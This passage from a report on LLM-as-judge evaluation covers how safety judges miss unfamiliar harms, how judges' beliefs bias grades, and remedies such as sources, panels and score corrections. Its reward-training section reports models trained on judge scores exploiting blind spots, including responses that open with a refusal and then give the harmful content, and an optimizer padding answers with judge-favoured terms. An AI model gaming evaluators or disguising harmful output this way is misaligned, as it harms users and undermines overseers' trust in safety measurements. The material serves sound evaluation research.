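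Zhang had no human labels to show which prompt was right. The same judge can agree closely with a person when given a suitable prompt. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 between the judge and a human annotator on 185 responses. But that judge also received a description of the harmful behaviour each response might assist. The result is good evidence about how the judge grades known harms, but little evidence about whether a judge would recognize a new one.

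### Agreement with the judge's beliefs

Safety judges often have to assess misinformation, and their own beliefs can affect grades that should depend on something else. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, had 15 models rate the persuasiveness of arguments from 1 to 7. Their ConvinceQA dataset contains 27,756 arguments about 1,263 subjective, harmful or misinformation claims, with matched arguments for opposing sides.

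The simplest items are single sentences with no supporting argument. Human raters gave the lowest score, 1, to both the claim that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19 and the claim that it cannot. In the researchers' example, a model scored the false claim 1 and the true one 6. For harmful claims, the average gap between a claim and its negation ranged from 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.56 for Aya-Expanse-8B. The largest gap on any set was about 3.4 points.

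None of four prompts, including one that told the judge to assess rhetoric regardless of agreement, removed the gap for harmful claims or misinformation. Such instructions widened the gap in 35% to 43% of conditions. Zahraei and colleagues also read the explanations for high scores given to bare assertions. In 88% of these cases, the model wrote that evidence was missing but still gave the high score.

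Swapping "can" for "cannot" barely changes the wording, so the gap reflects the judge's attitude to the claim. To test whether training could create such an attitude, the researchers trained OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents praising an invented man. The model's ratings of positive statements about him rose by up to 1.2 points on average, and its ratings of strong arguments against him fell by up to 1.1. Training on critical documents had the reverse effect. Familiarity with his name can't explain changes in opposite directions, but as with the other planted claims, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of content.

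Preference training, in which a model learns to favour one response over another, can widen the gap. For the model Tulu 3, the gap on misinformation under one prompt was 2.44 points after the first stage of fine-tuning, 3.29 after preference training and 3.14 after the final stage. Teaching a model to reject misinformation may therefore make it worse at grading other qualities of a text that contains misinformation.

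### When the score becomes a reward

Training a model on a judge's scores rewards whatever the judge overrates. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Before any training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. Two guard models also confidently missed 15 and 16 of those 30. The overlap would have been about 3 if their errors were independent of Jev's.

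The researchers then trained two small models with a reward of 1 − p on harmful requests, and used a separate guard model, Qwen3Guard, to estimate how much harm Jev missed. Missed harm fell in all 11 runs, significantly in seven. In the main Llama run, it fell from 1.48% of responses to 0.54%. But it usually made up a growing share of the harm that remained. For example, suppose a model gives 100 harmful responses and the judge catches 85. If training reduces the caught responses to 15 and the missed ones from 15 to 5, the missed share of the harm rises from 15% to 25%.

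When the researchers replaced the probability with a pass or fail as the reward, missed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. The rise was clear only for medical and mental-health requests, but with a second reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, there was no significant change on those requests.

When WildGuard supplied the reward instead of Jev, gpt-oss's grades showed missed harm doubling in one of two runs, from 0.95% to 2.01% of responses, while Qwen3Guard's grades showed no change. Most of the responses that accounted for the increase opened with a refusal and then supplied the requested content. Qwen3Guard marked only 18 of 310 such responses as unsafe, so refusal phrasing may still mislead some guard models, as the added apology misled older general-purpose judges.

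Human checks showed that Qwen3Guard had greatly overstated Jev's misses. Among sampled responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, people judged only 13.3% harmful. Ten responses that Jev had confidently passed were harmful according to the final human label, and GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught just one of them. But the two annotators often disagreed (kappa 0.21), and they never agreed that any of the ten was harmful. These misses may be borderline cases rather than unfamiliar harms, and the study didn't measure familiarity.

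Familiar wording has a clearer role in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), where an automatic optimizer raised a system's score by filling its explanations with terms the judge scored highly, without making the explanations more informative. The judge had matched human labels 80% of the time on the small set used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set.

### How a new kind of harm lowers the measured rate

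A judge that misses unfamiliar harms can make a more harmful model look safer. The following error rates are invented. Suppose a judge catches 90% of familiar harms and 30% of unfamiliar ones, and wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses. An old model and a new one each give 1,000 responses:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harms | 90 | 20 |
| Unfamiliar harms | 10 | 100 |
| Familiar harms caught | 81 | 18 |
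| Unfamiliar harms caught | 3 | 30 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 18 | 18 |
| Measured harm rate | 10.2% | 6.6% |
| True harm rate | 10% | 12% |

The measured rate falls by about a third while the true rate rises by a fifth. This discrepancy is hard to detect from the judge's accuracy, because the judge still grades 91% of the new model's responses correctly.

The usual correction for a judge's errors makes the estimate worse. If R is the measured harm rate, q the share of harms the judge catches and a the share of harmless responses it flags, the corrected rate is

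$$\hat{h} = \frac{R-a}{q-a}$$

On the old model's responses, q is 84% and a is 2%, so the formula gives the correct rate of 10%. With the same q, it gives 5.6% for the new model, less than half the true rate, because the judge now catches only 40% of the harms. Most of these harms are of a kind it rarely flags.

Having people read a random sample of the responses the judge passed would reveal the problem, provided they recognize the new kind of harm. Among 200 passed responses from each model, they should find about 4 harmful ones from the old model and 15 from the new one.

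## Choosing and improving a judge after the test

Reading a sample of the responses a judge passed can show that it misses something, but not how to fix it. The fix depends on which of the four kinds of claim the judge gets wrong and why. A judge that lacks the relevant knowledge needs evidence, but more evidence won't improve a judge that overrides what it already has.

| Result of the test | Likely problem | First thing to try |
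|---|---|---|
| d′ is similar for familiar and unfamiliar claims, but c is lower for familiar ones | The judge leans towards familiar claims | Separate cut-offs for the two groups |
| d′ is clearly lower for unfamiliar claims | The judge lacks information | The source material |
| The judge rejects answers that match a swapped reference | Memory overrides the reference | Another judge, or a program that makes the comparison |
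| d′ is near zero for every kind of claim | The verdicts don't depend on truth | An outside check |

One judge can show several of these patterns, and fixing one can affect another, so the tester should repeat the crossed test after each change.

### Moving the threshold

Some judges return a score, so the tester can choose the threshold above which a claim counts as true. As Cacioli points out, two models can have the same discrimination but very different thresholds, so they need different interventions. The mixed judge from the earlier examples accepted 95% of familiar truths and 40% of familiar falsehoods, but only 70% of unfamiliar truths and 10% of unfamiliar falsehoods. A single new threshold would hardly help, because this judge is too lenient with familiar claims and too strict with unfamiliar ones. With a separate threshold for each group, set midway between its truths and falsehoods,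 the judge would accept 82% to 83% of truths and 17% to 18% of falsehoods in both groups. Accuracy on the crossed set would rise from 79% to 82%.

Separate cut-offs would make the judge less accurate on an ordinary set of claims. In the earlier set of 400, 80% of the familiar claims were true and 80% of the unfamiliar ones were false, so the judge's leaning towards familiar claims helped it. Separate cut-offs would lower its accuracy there from 87% to 82%, but it would accept 82% of unfamiliar truths instead of 70%, and 17% of familiar falsehoods instead of 40%. Someone screening routine answers may reasonably skip this change, but someone grading new research should probably make it. It also requires a familiarity measure for every claim the judge grades, not just for the test set.

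### Supplying the source

If a judge is worse at telling true claims from false ones when they are unfamiliar, the obvious remedy is to give it the information it lacks. Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested this on seven public datasets. On one of them, LLM-AggreFact, which pairs claims with source texts, showing judges the source raised their balanced accuracy by about 0.2 (guessing scores 0.5). The worst of three judges scored 0.775 with the source, and the best scored 0.587 without it. Even the cheapest judge with the source therefore beat the most expensive one without it, although their prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17.

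The source helped in all eleven parts of that benchmark, but much less with some other material. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639 on another dataset's dialogues, and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. The judge apparently couldn't make good use of a long source.

A judge can find most errors without reading the whole source. For 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source. But it made 3.73 false complaints per error-free answer, up from 3.36, and so missed the target the researchers had set in advance. Removing those sentences and keeping the rest nearly tripled the false complaints. A simpler improvement was to number the source sentences and require a citation for each complaint, which reduced false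 complaints to 2.88 per error-free answer and lowered the share of errors found by half a percentage point.

Giving a judge the wrong source can be worse than giving it none. In another test, a judge made 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer without a source, 7.5 with the right one, and 20.9 with one taken from a different question. A system that retrieves passages automatically should therefore check that they are relevant before giving them to the judge.

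A reference answer is a poor substitute for the source when many answers would be acceptable. Kumar and colleagues had a judge look for errors in news summaries, with and without the original article and a correct reference summary. In this table, flagging a sentence counts as a "yes", so a negative c means the judge is biased toward flagging sentences. The d′ and c values are calculated from the published rates.

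| Judge also saw | Faulty sentences flagged | Sound sentences flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.6 | −1.3 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The article raised precision, the share of complaints that point to a real error, from 0.544 to 0.739. Adding the reference summary lowered it to 0.579, undoing 82% of the gain. This is probably because two good summaries select different facts, so a true sentence can look unsupported when the reference leaves it out.

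References helped on questions with one right answer. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 without help, 0.852 with the relevant facts and 0.919 with the reference answer alone. Part of that advantage comes from matching text, because a correct answer repeats the reference.

On the same questions, a judge without a source did better when it couldn't see the question. It flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it didn't. Kumar and colleagues suggest that seeing the question leads the judge to recall its own answer and use it as a reference. This explanation is uncertain because the two prompts also differed in wording, but it fits the swapped-reference results.

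The researchers committed to 83 testable predictions before running their experiments, based mostly on a theory from cybernetics. Of the 81 they tested, 50 went in the predicted direction and 32 met their targets. Most of the theory's numerical predictions failed. These failures count against the theory more than against the measurements. A bigger concern is that a small model decided whether each complaint matched a marked error in the news summaries and the 166 answers, and no person checked its decisions. The LLM-AggreFact scores don't have this weakness, because they come directly from human labels.

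Kumar and colleagues didn't measure familiarity, so a tester still has to check whether giving the judge a source removes the effect of familiarity. The tester can do this by repeating the crossed test with sources. If the judge only lacked information, its results on unfamiliar claims should then be close to its results on familiar ones.

When a judge overrides a reference from memory, switching to a larger judge trained to reason is a better first step than changing the prompt. Such judges mostly followed swapped references, while prompts alone helped only a little. For names and numbers, the judge can extract the final answer and let a program compare it with the reference. For longer texts, the judge can quote the passage that supports its verdict, and a program can confirm that the passage appears in the source.

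### When an outside check should decide

Changing the threshold doesn't help a judge whose verdicts don't depend on truth. The usual correction for known error rates doesn't help either. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, but it also failed on the new harms in the safety example. It divides by the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for true and false claims. If a judge accepts 52% of true claims and 48% of false ones, the divisor is 0.04, so an error of one percentage point in the measured pass rate changes the corrected estimate by 25 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this instability. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports an extreme case from a live system, where the judge flagged nothing in a batch in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The correction can't recover any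 of those defects.

In that situation, something other than the model has to settle the question. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judges that use tools, distinguishes several roles for those tools: bringing in outside facts, making evidence easier to inspect, and testing directly whether an answer works. The judge still has to weigh what it finds in the first two roles, but a direct test can replace its verdict.

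Running code is the simplest direct test of whether it works. An unusual style doesn't affect the result, whereas a judge that only reads the code has to predict how it will behave. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, found that judges were starting to use tools that run code, but that the practice wasn't yet widespread. Passing the tests shows only that the program handles the cases tested, so someone still has to decide whether those cases cover the requirement.

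A formal check can also cover an explanation. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) converts a model's written reasoning about a program into a formal representation, which verification tools then check. As with proof checkers, the weak point is the conversion, because the tools can approve a formal step that differs in meaning from the original sentence.

Most factual claims have no direct test, so the judge has to look for evidence. In *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026), a judge that evaluates reasoning about code can search for documentation to verify checkable claims, such as how a library function behaves. The judge decides when to search, so if familiarity makes it confident, it may never look up a popular error. Requiring a search for every checkable claim prevents this. The system should then remove near-copies from the results, since judges tend to count repeated reports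 as confirmation.

Checks matter even more when a system uses the judge's feedback to revise its work. Kumar and colleagues had models revise 1,080 responses to instructions such as length limits. The original responses met 84% of the instructions. This fell to 70% after feedback from a judge that had not been given the instructions, mostly because the feedback led the models to change things that were already right. It rose to 87% when the models were simply told to revise, to 88% with feedback from a judge that had been given the instructions, and to 90% with a program's list of the unmet instructions.

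### What a panel adds

Another common remedy is to have several judges vote. This works well if their errors are independent, but language models often make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how much errors overlapped among ten judges (five small open models, each used with two prompts). On 1,133 pairs of answers, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206.

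To see what that costs, let each judge's error on an item be 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, with variance σ² and the same correlation ρ between every pair of judges. The sum of n errors has n variance terms of σ² and n(n − 1) covariance terms of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

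For m independent judges, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With n = 10 and ρ = 0.206, this is 10/2.854, or about 3.5. Adding judges soon makes little difference, because the result can't exceed 1/ρ, which is about 4.9 here. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 4.7 independent ones. The formula describes how much the judges' average error varies, so it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

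Stronger judges' errors were more correlated. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. These models were right 91% to 93% of the time, so the estimate is based on few errors, but the low end of its 95% interval is still 0.42. Adding weaker models made a panel's errors more independent but didn't make it the most accurate. A mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges and got 91.5% right by majority vote, while the three strong models got 93.3%.

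Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found even less independence among nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, and the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The panel was 72.0% accurate on one dataset, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and 77.7% accurate on another, compared with 84.2% for its best member. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time on the first dataset. The correct label was the majority opinion of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. Limiting the panel to one judge per family didn't help.

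Sampling the same judge several times adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), errors from repeated samples of four Qwen3 models correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 on one benchmark. Five votes from the smallest model raised its accuracy there from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Familiarity could produce some of this overlap. Judges trained on similar web text will have been exposed to the same popular errors, and a discovery made after all their training cutoffs will be unfamiliar to all of them. Suppose several judges have the mixed judge's acceptance rates but otherwise err independently. Each misjudges 5% of familiar truths, 30% of unfamiliar truths, 40% of familiar falsehoods and 10% of unfamiliar falsehoods. On the crossed set, these uneven error rates alone give the judges' errors a correlation of 0.12, which makes ten judges equivalent to 4.8 independent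 ones.

Voting can even make the problem worse. If each of nine judges independently accepts a popular error 60% of the time, the majority accepts it 73% of the time.

It is unclear whether familiarity causes the overlap in real panels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were more accurate. In a small check, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models shared some confident wrong answers. It listed shared training data, common misconceptions and faulty questions as possible reasons. To investigate, a tester can calculate the error correlation within each of the four kinds of claim. If the correlation is much lower within each kind than in the pooled data, the judges share a tendency to get certain kinds wrong.

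Weighting the votes helps mainly by giving better judges more influence. In a test with three judges in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), weighting each judge by its accuracy raised overall accuracy from 84.7% with equal votes to 88.1%. Penalizing shared errors as well raised it only to 88.2%. Giving panel members different evidence, such as a source document for one and test results for another, is more promising, because a shared gap in training matters less when the judges don't rely on memory.

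### Correcting scores for perplexity

It is tempting to leave the judge alone and adjust its scores instead. The tester would record the perplexity of each answer, estimate how much the judge rewards low perplexity, and subtract that amount. (Ohi and colleagues reduced the bias with worked examples in the prompt, which is a different method.)

For judges that compare answers, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that the comparisons alone can't provide this estimate. Apart from a term for position, their model of the judge's preference for answer a over answer b is

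$$\log\frac{P(a\text{ wins})}{P(b\text{ wins})}=(q_a-q_b)+\beta(x_a-x_b)$$

where q is an answer's quality, x is a feature such as its length or perplexity, and β is the judge's bias. If we add δx to every answer's quality and subtract δ from β, all the predictions stay the same. Suppose a judge picks the more predictable of two answers 73% of the time, which is a log odds of 1. The whole preference could come from quality, or from bias, or from any mixture of the two. More votes only measure the total more precisely. In 48 sets of real verdicts, even 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about the split.

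Software will still produce a "corrected" score by assuming that quality and the feature are unrelated. Xu and colleagues found that the correction helped when the correlation between quality and the feature was low, but did harm once that correlation passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the setup. They tested elaborate wording rather than perplexity, but the proof applies to any fixed feature of an answer. The assumption is especially doubtful for familiarity, since true claims tend to be more familiar than false ones. A correction could therefore lower the scores of true claims because they are widely known.

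*Play Favorites* (2025), for example, found that judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the link effectively disappeared once the analysis included reference scores for quality. Penalizing length there would therefore have penalized better answers.

Xu and colleagues offer two solutions. The first is to label a few answers and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with those labels. With at least ten labelled answers, this check approved no harmful corrections in their tests, although their results are consistent with a rate of up to 6%. The second is to show the judge the same content in two forms, so that content can't explain a difference between the verdicts. For familiarity, this is the rewording test. It can measure the effect of familiar wording but not of familiar claims, because a claim can't be made less familiar to a judge without changing its content.

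Correcting for familiar claims therefore requires labelled claims of all four kinds. The crossed set provides them, and the regression coefficient for familiarity, β_F, gives the size of the adjustment. Subtracting it works like setting separate cut-offs and has the same drawback on ordinary claims. If the perplexity score is noisy, the correction will also leave some of the bias.

### What to report

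A newer judge needn't be a better one. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases of two model families, and only two showed a gain that survived correction for multiple tests. A different judge came out best on three of their four datasets. A report should therefore give readers enough detail to tell whether its results apply to their own judge and material:

- The judge's exact version and training cutoff, along with its prompt, reasoning setting, sources and tools.
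- The familiarity measure, including the model or corpus behind it, and whether it covers the wording, the claim or the names.
- Acceptance rates for familiar truths, unfamiliar truths, familiar falsehoods and unfamiliar falsehoods, with the number of claims of each kind and the number of replies the software couldn't read.
- d′ and c for familiar and unfamiliar claims separately, with standard errors.
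- For a panel, the average error correlation and the accuracy of its best member.
- The events that will trigger a new test: a new judge version, a change to the prompt or sources, or a move to another subject. The report should also set a date for retesting an unchanged judge, because each month more of the claims it grades will postdate its training.
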